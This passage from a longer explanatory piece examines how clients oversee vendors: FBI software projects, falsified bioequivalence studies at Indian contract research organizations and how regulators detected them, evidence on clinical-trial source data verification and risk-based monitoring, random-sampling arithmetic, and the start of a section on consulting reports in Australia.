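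The evidence that a client needs engineers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they should be in charge. Hired engineers quickly found basic flaws in the Virtual Case File, and someone with the same skills could have looked two years earlier. Sentinel shows that a client can finish a difficult system under its own technical direction, but not whether the FBI succeeded because of its engineers, the shorter cycles or the smaller task. The engineers and the shorter cycles are also hard to separate, because a client gains little from seeing working software every few weeks if nobody there can judge it.

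### Advice from government digital teams

Other governments and agencies had similar failures. Britain set up its Government Digital Service in 2011. The United States set up the US Digital Service and a consulting group called 18F in 2014, after the troubled launch of the health insurance site HealthCare.gov. All three urged agencies to start small, test early with real users, release software often and employ people who understand technology. The National Research Council had given the FBI much of the same advice in 2004, when it recommended that the bureau use prototypes, set specific milestones and rapidly increase its own expertise.

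The advisers disagreed more about contracts. One of the FBI's project managers concluded from the Virtual Case File that the bureau should use only fixed-price contracts with award fees, which would need much more complete requirements. But the National Research Council thought it essentially impossible to specify every requirement of such a system in advance. 18F recommended paying for a development team's time, with a government employee setting its priorities. That avoids a dispute over every change, but it is safe only if the employee can tell whether the team is doing good work.

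This advice comes from people who work in such teams and believe in them, and failed projects are a biased sample. Some agencies surely followed the same practices and failed anyway, and others surely bought simple systems successfully without engineers of their own.

### The cost of keeping expertise in-house

A client that can review everything its vendor does spends part of what it hoped to save by outsourcing. Sentinel's planned budget included $305 million for Lockheed Martin and $120 million for the program office, or about 39 cents of oversight for each dollar of the contract. Suppose the retail chain could build its payroll system for $1.4 million or buy it for $1 million. If overseeing the vendor also cost 39 cents per dollar, only about $10,000 of the $400,000 saving would be left.

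A few good engineers cost far less than a program office. Employing three at $200,000 a year each from June 2001 to December 2003 would have cost the FBI $1.5 million. They would have paid for themselves by cutting the chance of the $104.5 million loss by only one and a half percentage points. Three people could not have read everything that 250 people wrote, but they could have questioned the main design decisions and sampled the code. A client that insists on reading every line has to spend more on review as the vendor writes more, and AI agents make this problem considerably worse.

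Finding client-side engineers may be harder than paying them. Mueller spent 8 to 12 months looking for a chief information officer while candidates fell through, and in 2005 he was still not certain that the FBI could fully examine a vendor's software. The National Research Council believed the bureau already had the authority to offer competitive pay. It recommended long-term, high-status careers for technical staff, since good engineers may not stay where their work is treated as secondary.

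A retail chain that buys one payroll system every fifteen years cannot offer such a career. It could share a reviewer with other firms or hire one for a few days a month, as long as the reviewer doesn't also work for the vendor. It would still need an employee who knows the system well enough to ask the reviewer the right questions and who stays after the project ends.

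## Falsified studies at contract research organizations

Contract research organizations (CROs) run many laboratory studies and clinical trials for drug companies. The FBI's managers could not judge the code they were buying, whereas a drug company, called the sponsor, usually has employees who could judge a clinical study. But those employees are rarely present when the CRO carries it out, so the sponsor has to decide whether to believe the measurements it receives.

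### What a generic drug company buys

A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a medicine usually has to show that the copy delivers the same amount of the active substance into the blood as the original, at about the same speed. Regulators call this *bioequivalence*. The company does not have to repeat the original trials on patients.

In a common design, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the generic on one occasion and the original on another, in random order. Staff draw blood many times after each dose, and a laboratory measures how much of the drug each sample contains. The results give each volunteer one concentration curve for each product. From each curve, a statistician takes the peak concentration and the area under the curve, which measures total exposure to the drug.

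The statistician then divides the generic's figure by the original's for each volunteer and takes the geometric mean of these ratios, so ratios of 1.25 in one volunteer and 0.80 in another cancel out (1.25 × 0.80 = 1). The study normally passes if the 90 percent confidence interval around this mean lies between 0.80 and 1.25 for both measures.

The client can check this arithmetic itself and send someone to watch volunteers swallow tablets and give blood. But it cannot tell from a table of concentrations whose blood was in each tube when the laboratory analyzed it.

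### Duties the client keeps

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Illinois, was one of the largest American testing firms when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to investigate it in 1976. In its animal tests, staff had replaced dead rats without recording it and reported results of tests that nobody had done. The FDA responded with its Good Laboratory Practice rules, which took effect in 1979. The rules require a laboratory to follow a written protocol, keep its raw data, open its records to FDA inspectors, and have a quality assurance unit separate from the staff who run the study. They apply to animal and other preclinical studies, while a parallel set of standards, Good Clinical Practice, covers studies on people.

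Outsourcing a study transfers only part of the legal responsibility. Under the US regulation 21 CFR 312.52, which applies to trials of investigational drugs, a sponsor may transfer any of its obligations to a CRO if it describes them in writing. The CRO then answers to the FDA for those obligations, and the sponsor keeps any that the document leaves out. Under ICH E6, the international guideline on good clinical practice, a sponsor can hand over every task but is still ultimately responsible for the reliability of the data. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* also says drug companies must ensure the integrity of their study data. So if a regulator rejects a CRO's data, the client can lose its approval even if it didn't know about the problem.

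### Three European reviews

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) can recommend suspending a medicine's authorization, and the European Commission then makes a binding decision. EMA has reviewed the medicines tested at three Indian contract research organizations. The table combines figures from EMA's *GVK Biosciences* (2015), *Synchron Research Service*, *Synchron* (2022) and *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023).

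| CRO | What was irregular | Who found it | Medicines suspended | Medicines kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVK Biosciences, Hyderabad | Manipulated heart recordings | French medicines agency | About 700 | About 300 |
| Synchron, Ahmedabad | Matching blood curves from different volunteers | FDA | About 100 | About 20, and later 8 more |
| Synapse Labs, Pune | Matching blood curves, poor control of computer data | Spanish medicines agency | Most of over 400 | About 35 |

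The GVK figures count each form and strength of a medicine separately, so they are not directly comparable with the other two. The Synapse total includes some medicines that were still awaiting authorization.

Doctors use electrocardiograms (ECGs) to check that trial volunteers' hearts are healthy. According to FDAnews' *700 Drugs Face Suspension in EU Over GVK Biosciences Flap*, GVK submitted one person's ECG for several volunteers. EMA found that such manipulation had gone on for at least five years. British and French inspectors visited the company in May 2014 (Hurtmanns, 2015, *European Union Article 31 referral procedures*). Brennan (2014), in *French regulator raises concerns over Indian CRO studies*, quotes a letter in which the French agency questioned trials from as far back as July 2008, seven years before the Commission's final decision.

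GVK BIO protested that the French agency had found duplicate ECGs in only nine studies. It pointed out that the agency had not considered the recordings essential to showing bioequivalence. MDedge's *EMA wants to suspend drugs due to data manipulation* confirms that the French agency also said its findings should not be extrapolated to other activities at the site. EMA nevertheless doubted all the site's trials because the manipulation was systematic, had lasted for years and had involved several staff members.

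A false ECG does not show that anyone tampered with the blood data, so GVK had a reasonable point. But regulators do not have to prove that each study is false, because a generic company has to show that its medicine is equivalent. EMA therefore let a medicine stay on the market if its owner had enough evidence from elsewhere.

In the Synapse review, whether a drug avoided suspension depended largely on what other evidence its maker had. According to EMA's *Assessment report* (2024), two companies' versions of metformin, a diabetes drug, avoided suspension because another CRO had tested the highest and lowest strengths, which made Synapse's study of the middle one unnecessary. Makers of the antidepressant nortriptyline avoided suspension with laboratory tests of how the tablets dissolve, which regulators accept for drugs that the body absorbs easily and completely. A combination of sitagliptin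 and metformin avoided suspension in one strength but not in another. The makers of slow-release nevirapine, an HIV drug, had two suitable studies from other sites, but EMA still recommended suspension because Synapse had run the third, which was the most sensitive to differences between products.

A client could have protected itself by using more than one CRO, but only if the other CRO's study could replace the suspect one. Under a tenth of the medicines in the Synapse review had enough other evidence, compared with about 30 percent of the forms and strengths in the GVK review.

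Regulators were also slow to act once they had found a problem. The FDA inspected Synchron in November 2019 but did not reject its data until September 2021. The European review began in January 2022, and EMA's *CHMP List of questions* (2022) cites the FDA's rejection. The Commission issued its decision in November 2022, three years after the inspection. At Synapse, the earliest suspect studies dated from 2013, eleven years before the Commission acted.

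### The matching curves at Synchron

In a letter to Synchron, the FDA describes a study whose results seemed to reverse partway through. The generic produced higher drug levels in the blood than the original in the first 41 volunteers, and lower levels in the other 31. The inspectors asked Synchron to analyze the two groups separately.

| Volunteers | Ratio of peak concentrations (90% interval) | Ratio of total exposure (90% interval) | Result |
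|---|---|---|---|
| 1–41 | 1.36 (1.16–1.59) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | Fail |
| 42–72 | 0.74 (0.61–0.89) | 0.75 (0.63–0.89) | Fail |
| All 72 | 1.04 (0.90–1.19) | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) | Pass |

Each group failed on its own, but together they passed because their errors cancelled out. Fuglsang's *Detection of data manipulation in bioequivalence trials* (2021) explains how a laboratory can produce this pattern deliberately. The laboratory analyzes the early samples and sees that the study is going to fail. It then reanalyzes some of the same blood under other volunteers' numbers, with the generic and original labels switched.

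Suppose volunteer 1 has a peak drug concentration of 130 after the generic and 100 after the original, a ratio of 1.30. The laboratory tests volunteer 1's spare samples as volunteer 42's, switching the generic and original labels. Volunteer 42 then appears to have a ratio of 100/130, or 0.77, and the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1. The laboratory can also dilute samples whose concentrations are too high. Fuglsang notes that the standard official tests cannot detect any of this.

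But the trick leaves two supposedly different people with nearly the same curve. The FDA found 16 such pairs in the Synchron study. Because 72 volunteers form 2,556 possible pairs, a single match might be a coincidence, but 16 are much harder to explain. Every match also paired someone from the first group with someone from the second, which is true of only about half of all possible pairs. If the matches had been random, all 16 would have joined the two groups only about once in 70,000 times.

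The inspectors also found a notebook among loose papers. It listed pairs of numbers that corresponded to 14 of the 16 pairs of volunteers. The last pair had "B.F." written next to it, which Synchron said probably meant a batch failure. The only batch failure in the study's records had affected that pair.

Synchron said that a freezer custodian had used the notebook to track pre-dose blood samples that needed reanalysis. The FDA checked this explanation against the company's own records and found that samples from 66 volunteers had needed reanalysis, but the page listed only 28 numbers. For 13 of those, the custodian had never taken the sample out of the freezer. Synchron also did not explain why such a list would arrange the numbers in pairs.

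The company's other explanation was that the drug affects the same person differently from one day to the next. The FDA replied that such variation would be spread across all the volunteers and would make matching curves less likely. Synchron also named four other studies with the same reversal to show that it could happen naturally. The FDA already suspected all four and had found no such pattern in other CROs' studies of the same drugs, so the examples counted against the company. The agency told Synchron that "we have no reason to believe that any data you have generated is reliable".

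### Screening data before an inspection

Kara Scheibner, one of the two FDA inspectors at Synchron, describes the agency's method in a set of training slides, *Analytical Data Integrity*. FDA staff review the data a company has submitted before they visit the laboratory. They plot the ratio for each volunteer in order, looking for a trend that changes partway through, and compare the volunteers' curves. They then use the visit to look for an innocent explanation, such as accidentally switched tubes, or for signs of intent.

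The FDA inspected another Indian CRO, Panexcell, during the same five days in 2019 as Synchron, and rejected both companies' data at the same time. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Data Integrity Violations at Panexcell Clinical Lab*, the two companies were unrelated but had committed similar violations. The FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024) reports that staff concluded, solely from data anomalies in several applications, that someone had falsified Synapse's data.

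Software can now make many of these comparisons. In *Data Manipulation in Bioequivalence* (2024), Helmut Schütz of the Medical University of Vienna lists several programs, including the FDA's DABERS and one of his own, and describes their limits. None is a true statistical test with a known rate of false alarms, and someone still has to decide how similar two curves can be before they become suspicious. A study that measures several substances may give contradictory signals. Separate groups of volunteers can also differ by chance, and a CRO that knows how the software works may be able to fool it.

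In *Evaluation of Incurred Subject Period Re-analysis (ISPR) as a Tool to Distinguish*, Fuglsang, Dogra and Sharma (2024) consider re-analysis as a way to tell fraudulent pairs of curves from innocent ones. They also note that no formal test for duplicates exists, although companies have lost hundreds of marketing authorizations because of them. For now, screening is most convincing when it finds many matches, as at Synchron, so a careful forger who copied only two or three curves might escape detection.

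### Why clients' audits missed it

Some of Synapse's clients told EMA that their staff had monitored every study on site and seen no problem with the data. They added that the FDA and several European regulators had inspected Synapse and found it compliant. EMA answered that violations of this kind are difficult, and sometimes impossible, to detect during an inspection.

One reason is that false data can have complete records. The FDA agreed that Synchron's study records were complete but questioned whether they were valid. If a technician tests volunteer 1's blood under volunteer 42's number, the machine prints a real measurement of the wrong person's blood. A monitor who then does source data verification, which means comparing the printout with the reported figure, will find that the two match.

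Reanalyzing a sample does not show whether it was substituted, because a substituted sample gives much the same concentration the second time. Synchron reanalyzed some samples at the request of the World Health Organization and offered the results in its defence, but the FDA said they did not explain the anomalies. A client would learn more by having the clinic split each blood sample when it is drawn and send half to another laboratory under a code the CRO does not know. Splitting even a random selection of samples would make switching them afterwards much riskier.

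Clients usually arrange their visits in advance, which gives a dishonest CRO time to hide evidence. An unannounced visitor might have a better chance of finding something like Synchron's notebook. But the Spanish inspectors in the Synapse case did not need a surprise visit, because they found matching curves in more than 20 studies from 2013 to 2018 without going to Pune.

A regulator can also compare studies from many companies, while a client normally sees only its own. The FDA treats which drug company uses which CRO as confidential, so clients could not easily find each other and pool their data. The lack of shared data explains only part of the failure, because all 16 matching pairs at Synchron came from one study, and a client with the full data could have found them by plotting the curves.

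Schütz advises companies to do that before they submit an application. After the Spanish inspection, some of Synapse's clients ran software of this kind and found overlapping curves in only two studies. EMA would not accept the other studies on that basis, because Synapse's quality system had failed and other parts of the trials could have gone wrong too. A client can therefore use screening to find a bad study, but not to restore a CRO's reputation afterwards.

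Clients also have less reason to look for falsified studies than for software faults. A payroll system that miscalculates wages hurts the organization that bought it, whereas a falsified bioequivalence study helps the client get its medicine onto the market and costs it money only if a regulator finds out. Some clients may therefore have been content with a passing result and orderly records, much as some software companies were content with an appraiser who asked few questions.

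### Whether the bans deter falsification

A regulator can punish a CRO much more severely than any single client can. The FDA refused all of Synchron's and Panexcell's data and, according to its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2021), told their clients to have another CRO repeat any study essential for approval. Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data* reports that this affected between 100 and 200 generic applications. Pharmacists could still dispense those medicines, but the FDA no longer recommended substituting them automatically for the brand-name drug.

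A penalty this large should deter a CRO even if the chance of discovery is small, just as the retail chain's payroll vendor could have reason to stay honest even if the chain missed most bad updates. But the people who switch the samples may not own the company, and may have left before it is banned. The threat also deters less after the first offence, because a CRO that has falsified one study already stands to lose all its business.

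New cases have continued to appear, with FDA notices about Semler Research in 2016, Panexcell and Synchron in 2021, Synapse in 2024 and Raptim Research in 2025. These dates are weak evidence of whether bans work, because they show when the FDA acted rather than when the falsification took place. Better screening will also turn up more old cases even if fewer CROs are cheating.

The Synapse studies are a slightly better test of whether bans deter falsification. Some of the suspect studies date from 2018, three years after the GVK suspensions and two years after the notice about Semler, so the earlier bans did not stop everyone. They may still have discouraged other CROs whose honest studies never made the news. To measure that, regulators would have to screen a random sample of studies from before and after a ban and compare how many looked suspicious.

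The bans probably do more to change how clients behave. A company can lose its authorization because of studies that a CRO falsified for someone else, so companies have a reason to investigate a CRO before hiring it and to have a second source of data. But the bans also make some honest studies worthless, and their owners have to test the medicines on new volunteers to prove something that was already true.

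### Whether patients were harmed

Despite the suspensions, EMA reported no evidence of harm or lack of effectiveness linked to the studies at GVK or Synchron, and its *Synapse* (2024) reports none for Synapse. The FDA searched safety reports for medicines tested at Synchron, Panexcell and Synapse and found no signs of a problem. EMA also allowed national authorities to postpone suspending medicines that patients could not do without. For the Synapse medicines, the delay could last up to two years, but the companies had to submit new data within one year.

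The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the medicines were equivalent. If a generic delivers too little of a drug, a patient may get worse and the doctor may blame the disease. EMA rejected companies' appeals to their safety records partly because safety monitoring might not detect such a difference. The medicines it recommended suspending included a version of digoxin, a heart drug whose harmful dose is not far above its effective dose.

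Falsification does not prove that a medicine was bad. The manipulated recordings at GVK had no bearing on how much of a drug reached the blood. The Synchron study is more worrying because, if the results for the first 41 volunteers were genuine, the generic produced a peak blood level about 36 percent higher than the original did. Repeating the studies at reliable CROs would be a much better test of the medicines than waiting for patients to report side effects.

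## How much checking clinical trial data finds

Some of Synapse's clients had sent monitors to every study and still missed the false data. Researchers have also measured how many errors monitors find and how many they miss in ordinary trials, where patients take a medicine at many hospitals and most errors are honest mistakes. They have studied whether checking more of the data makes a trial better.

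### Comparing the database with the patient's record

Suppose a hospital takes part in a trial of a blood pressure drug. A nurse measures a patient's blood pressure as 152 over 94 and writes it in the medical record. A coordinator later types 125 over 94 into the trial's electronic form. In source data verification (SDV), a monitor working for the sponsor or its CRO travels to the hospital and checks each value in the form against the patient's record. When two values differ, the monitor sends the hospital a *query*, a request to correct or explain the difference.

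Source data verification (SDV) checks only whether data were copied correctly from the patient's record to the trial's form. If the nurse misread the instrument, the record and the form contain the same wrong number, and the monitor finds no discrepancy.

Checking trial data against source records is slow. In *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*, Lane, Davis and colleagues (2013) had two experienced data managers do this on nine hospital visits in Britain. The managers obtained 90 percent of the records they asked for and spent an average of 51 minutes on each participant. They also needed some medical knowledge to interpret the records.

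*Source Data Verification (SDV) Quality in Clinical Research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that SDV takes up 46 percent of monitors' time on site and 25 to 40 percent of the cost of a trial. In a $20 million trial, SDV would cost $5 million to $8 million. The estimates are rough, and the one for monitors' time dates from 2006.

### Few values change, but visits turn up missing events

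*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) analyzed the electronic records of 1,168 completed trials by 53 sponsors. Only 3.7 percent of values changed after a hospital first entered them. In a trial with 100,000 values, that would be 3,700 changes. Automatic checks in the data-entry software would account for about 1,400 of them, source data verification for 1,100, and other reviewers, such as statisticians and safety staff, for 1,200.

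The figure for SDV is approximate. Sheetz and colleagues credited SDV with any change that followed a monitor's query. They also credited it with changes made soon after a monitor had checked data from the same visit, unless another reviewer had asked for them. Other reviewers might have found some of these errors later. The records also did not show which values were important. An error in a patient's height rarely matters, but 1,100 errors about who had a stroke could change a trial's conclusion.

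Monitors' visits may do more to uncover side effects that a hospital has failed to report. Software can flag a missing blood pressure reading, because every patient should have one, but it can't flag a missing side effect in the same way, because many patients never have one. Hospitals entered 7.5 percent of all adverse events within a day of a monitor's first check of the relevant patient visit, and 11.8 percent within a week. For serious adverse events, the figures were 1.7 and 3.6 percent. Some of these entries were probably late for other reasons, such as a delayed laboratory result, so the percentages are closer to an upper limit on what the monitors found.

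Source data verification (SDV) compares reported data with the patient's record, but a monitor has to read the record more broadly to find an unreported event. This broader reading, called *source data review*, also checks whether the hospital followed the trial's rules and documented its work properly. Eight drug companies classified 1,376 major or critical findings from their own audits by what had gone wrong. About 11 percent related to SDV, 39 percent to source data review, and 28 percent to how the doctor in charge at the hospital supervised the trial. But these companies were already doing a lot of SDV, so auditors may have found few copying errors because monitors had already corrected them.

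Sheetz and colleagues conclude that SDV has a negligible effect on data quality. They worked for drug companies, which would save money by doing less SDV, and for Medidata, which sells software for running trials. Their data support the weaker conclusion that checking every value is an expensive way to find copying errors.

### How many errors the monitors miss

In *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials*, Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues (2015) measured how many errors remained in trial data after monitoring. They compared more than 3 million values with the original records for 2,566 participants in three phase III trials, the large trials that usually come before a drug's approval. They found that 0.45 percent of the values were wrong and that every hospital's data contained some errors.

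Where monitors had checked everything during the trial, 0.27 percent of values were still wrong, compared with 0.53 percent where they had checked only part. Each participant had roughly 1,200 values, so full checking left about three errors per participant instead of six. Andersen and colleagues calculate that monitors had to check about 370 values to avoid one error. They found only minor differences between fully and partly checked participants in the variables that mattered most for safety and effectiveness.

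Their second check was also SDV, so it presumably missed some errors too. Hamidi and colleagues looked for studies that had measured the accuracy of SDV and found 28 relevant articles, 16 with numerical results. None gave the share of all errors that SDV finds, because calculating it requires knowing every error in the data, and these studies had only compared one round of checking with another. Hamidi and colleagues find it ironic that a trial must keep calibration records for its measuring devices but not for the people who check its data. A sponsor could estimate the share itself by planting known errors in a copy of the data and counting how many the monitors found.

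Several of the studies found that correcting the errors did not change a trial's results. Random copying errors tend to affect both treatment groups alike, so they make the comparison less precise without favoring either group. In two studies, the corrections affected at least one analysis. One of these two had few other quality controls before source data verification (SDV), so a final check probably matters more when nobody has checked the data earlier.

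Some trials may be able to avoid copying values by hand by using software to transfer them directly from a hospital's electronic records into the trial database. A computer can then confirm that the two match.

### Checking what matters most

In risk-based monitoring, a sponsor decides before the trial which data could change the trial's conclusion or reveal a danger to patients. For the blood pressure drug, these might include consent forms, eligibility, doses, strokes and serious side effects. Monitors check these items against the patients' records, often for only a sample of patients.

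Statisticians check the rest of the data from an office by comparing hospitals with each other. Suppose 49 hospitals report side effects in about 30 percent of their patients, and the fiftieth reports them in 5 percent. Its patients may be unusually healthy, or its staff may be failing to report side effects, so the sponsor sends a monitor to find out. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods of this kind, which go by names such as central statistical monitoring and triggered monitoring.

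The main test of risk-based monitoring is ADAMON, which Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) describe in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*. They randomly assigned 213 hospitals and other sites in 11 academic trials to extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. High-risk trials did not take part, because they would have needed nearly full monitoring anyway.

| What monitors did | Extensive monitoring | Risk-adapted, medium-risk trial | Risk-adapted, low-risk trial |
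|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | At least one a year, and as many as full checking required | Usually at least one a year, or three at a site with problems | One |
| Consent forms | All patients | All patients | All patients recruited before the visit |
| Other key data | All patients | At least 20% of patients, or 50% at a site with problems | At least 20% of patients |
| Remaining data | All patients | One patient | None |

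One of the trials compared two ways of surgically closing an opening in the bowel. *Hand-suture versus stapling for closure of loop ileostomy* lists the trial's key data as consent, eligibility, the treatment performed, outcomes and serious adverse events.

Afterwards, auditors who did not know how each site had been monitored examined the files of 1,618 patients. They looked for remaining major violations, such as treating an ineligible patient or failing to measure an outcome. They found at least one for 64 percent of patients under extensive monitoring and 59 percent under risk-adapted monitoring. The two rates were almost equal after adjustment for differences between trials and sites. Given the statistical uncertainty, extensive monitoring could have reduced the rate by at most 8.2 percentage points. It took about twice as many visits and 2.7 times as many hours on site as risk-adapted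 monitoring.

Brosteanu and colleagues had expected violations in only 5 to 10 percent of patients. The rate was much higher partly because the definitions were strict. Most of the consent problems, for example, concerned the date beside the patient's signature, and auditors found no evidence that any patient had joined a trial unknowingly. Complicated and sometimes ambiguous trial rules also contributed to the high rate.

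ADAMON gives a rough measure of how well monitors checked consent forms. Both monitors and auditors examined the consent process for 1,402 patients. Monitors reported a problem for 432 of them, and auditors later found one for 76 others. The monitors therefore found at most 85 percent of the patients with problems, since both groups may have missed some. A long medical record is probably harder to check than a consent form.

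### Why more visits made little difference

A monitor often arrives too late to prevent a violation. The hospital can correct a wrong date on a form, but it can't go back and take a blood count that was due last month. Violations also did not become consistently rarer among later patients at a site, so staff apparently learned little from the monitors' visits. Hamidi and colleagues suggest another explanation for results like ADAMON's, which is that SDV may miss so many errors that doing less of it changes little.

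The overall result also hides a likely benefit of extensive monitoring. Auditors counted a serious adverse event as a violation whether the hospital had reported it late or not at all. A monitor who finds an unreported event therefore does not improve the audit score, even though the finding helps the sponsor learn about a danger. Under extensive monitoring, 18 percent of these violations were events that the hospital had never reported, compared with 31 percent under risk-adapted monitoring.

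The French study OPTIMON similarly compared the drug industry's usual monitoring with monitoring adjusted to patients' level of risk. Its registry record, Veeva's *Optimisation of monitoring for clinical research studies*, describes a randomized trial with a planned 1,800 patients. The study aimed to show that the risk-adjusted approach was no worse at producing accurate data that met regulatory requirements.

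The Cochrane review *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* (2021) pooled two large studies that compared risk-based with extensive monitoring. The proportion of participants with a major or critical finding was 1.03 times as high under risk-based monitoring, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33. If half the participants had such a finding under extensive monitoring, that interval would mean between 41 and 67 percent did under risk-based monitoring. Cochrane is moderately certain that the risk-based approach is no worse, but the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable difference in either direction.

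Another study in the review tested whether site visits were necessary. Every site had central statistical monitoring and checked its own work, and some also received yearly visits. Major or critical problems were found for 6.4 percent of participants at visited sites and 3.8 percent at the others. The visits presumably revealed problems that were missed at the other sites. None of the missed problems seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results, and the visits cost an extra $2 million.

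It is less clear whether sponsors can tell which hospitals to visit. In *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) tested this in three cancer trials. They paired hospitals whose data had triggered a warning with hospitals that would not normally have been visited then, and sent monitors to both. Cochrane's pooled result from two studies favored triggered visits, but was too imprecise to show that the warnings identified the right hospitals.

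*Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* examined 43 academic studies that were classified by risk under ADAMON's system. Monitors visited the high-risk studies more often but did not report more findings in them. The organizers of these studies may have planned them more carefully because of the risk. Each finding cost $166 on average, and few concerned patients' safety.

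### What ICH E6(R3) asks of sponsors

American and European regulators promoted risk-based monitoring in 2013, before researchers had published most of this evidence. According to *Monitoring in practice*, sponsors were to develop a "systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach" under the 2016 version of the international guideline, ICH E6(R2). Companies were slow to change, and Hamidi and colleagues put the industry's adoption of reduced source data verification at 20 percent before the COVID-19 pandemic.

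The current version, ICH E6(R3), took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the date for a second annex. The US FDA released its final guidance on E6(R3) in September 2025 (Galio, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*, 2026).

Under E6(R3), a sponsor should identify the factors that are critical to a trial's quality and concentrate on them in proportion to the risk. It should also design the trial to prevent errors, partly by removing unnecessary complexity. ADAMON's results support this, because many of its violations came from complicated rules, which more checking would not have simplified. The annexes allow different approaches if the sponsor can justify them and they achieve the guideline's purpose.

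Sponsors must still oversee work they give to contract research organizations. In *The Impact of ICH E6(R3) on GCP* (2025), published by ACRP, an association of clinical research professionals, the consultant Leslie Sam says the best form of oversight depends on the situation. She says the industry is still working out how to demonstrate the required quality in some cases. A sponsor therefore has more freedom to choose what to check, but must defend its choice.

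### What a random sample can find

The retail chain with the payroll system faces a similar choice, because it cannot check every payslip. Suppose 2 percent of the payslips contain a fault. The probability that a randomly chosen payslip is correct is 0.98, and the probability that 100 are all correct is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. Checking 100 therefore finds at least one fault with a probability of about 87 percent. For a fault rate *f* and *n* random checks, the general formula is:

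probability of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of items with a fault | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

The total number of items hardly affects how much a random sample reveals, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. A hundred random checks are about as informative for a million payslips as for ten thousand, and the same arithmetic applies to trial data or an AI agent's output.

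If all 100 payslips are correct, the chain still cannot conclude that there are no faults, because a fault rate of 3 percent would produce a clean sample about one time in twenty. It can be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 3 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so 1,000 clean payslips would lower it to 0.3 percent.

A reviewer who misses some faults can still be useful. If the chain's reviewer notices only half of them, a 2 percent fault rate corresponds to the table's 1 percent rate, and the chance of finding at least one fault in 100 checks falls from 87 to 63 percent.

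A client can judge a vendor's process by checking a sample, but most of the errors will remain in the work. If 200 of 10,000 payslips are wrong, checking 100 will find two on average and leave 198. The client then has to find out what caused those two errors and correct every payslip with the same cause. In the ADAMON study, monitors reported problems for 64 percent of the patients they checked under risk-adapted monitoring and 62 percent under extensive monitoring, which suggests that a sample can give a fair picture of the whole.

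A small sample can miss a rare but harmful fault, so ADAMON's monitors checked consent for every patient and sampled only the other data. The chain could similarly check every payslip above $10,000 and randomly sample the rest.

### When the sample misleads

The formula assumes that the vendor does not know which items the client will check. If the payroll vendor knows that the chain always examines payslips from head office, it can prepare those carefully and neglect the shops. The chain could then check 1,000 head office payslips and find no faults, even if two percent of all payslips were wrong. Hospitals under risk-based monitoring may likewise learn which data the monitors usually check and take less care with the rest. A client can reduce this problem by choosing the sample after the vendor has delivered the work and including some items that seem unimportant.

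Sampling also fails if the source record is false, as with the blood samples that Synchron apparently switched. Checking every value would fail too. To find this kind of fault, the client needs evidence that the vendor did not produce. For example, the retail chain could ask a random selection of employees what hours they worked, rather than only comparing their payslips with the hours in the vendor's system.

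## Consulting reports and the Deloitte refund in Australia

A trial monitor can check a reported blood pressure against the hospital's record, but a client that buys business advice has no similar record to check it against. Suppose the retail chain pays a consulting firm to decide which of its 200 shops to close. The consultants name 30, the chain closes them, and profits rise the following year. The advice may have been good, or shoppers may have had more money to spend. The chain will never see how the 30 shops would have done if it had kept them. If profits fall instead, the consultants can argue that profits would have fallen further without the closures, or that managers carried out the plan badly.

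Consulting is therefore closer to a pure credence good than payroll software is, because nobody can calculate the right number of shops.

### What clients rely on instead

Most clients first consider the firm's name, since a well-known firm has a lot of future business to lose. But the firm has thousands of employees and only a few work on the client's project, so clients also care which partner is in charge. The partner is a senior co-owner of the firm who sells the project, signs off on the report and hopes to sell the next one. Junior staff usually do much of the analysis.

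Consultants often deliver their work in stages, such as interim findings, a draft and a final report, and are paid for each. The client can object while changes are still easy to make, though it mostly checks whether the document is clear and answers the agreed questions. A steering committee of the client's managers may also meet the consultants every few weeks. These managers know the business and will notice if, for example, the consultants overlook a lease that is about to end. But they may also push for a conclusion they already favor.

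A client can ask a second firm for another opinion, which is most useful if that firm repeats the analysis from the original data. This costs more, and the second firm may want to win the follow-up work. If the two firms disagree, the client still has to decide which is right.

Australian federal departments must buy most of their consultancy from an approved list of firms, the Management Advisory Services Panel. According to the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026), Finance assesses each firm's capability and recent experience before listing it. Departments can ask for consultants with particular qualifications, and the guide recommends paying firms as they reach milestones. Finance judges firms' performance partly by surveying departments on their satisfaction. The survey can reveal a late or careless firm,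 but a department that cannot judge advice may be satisfied with bad advice.

### The review of an automated penalty system

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations penalizes people on unemployment benefits, for example by pausing their payments, through a system of rules and software called the Targeted Compliance Framework. InnovationAus' *Govt’s employment tech raises legal doubts* reports that the department had repaid $1.2 million to almost 1,300 people whom it may have penalized illegally because of IT faults (amounts in this case are in Australian dollars). The department's head said she was no longer satisfied that some of the programs were operating lawfully.

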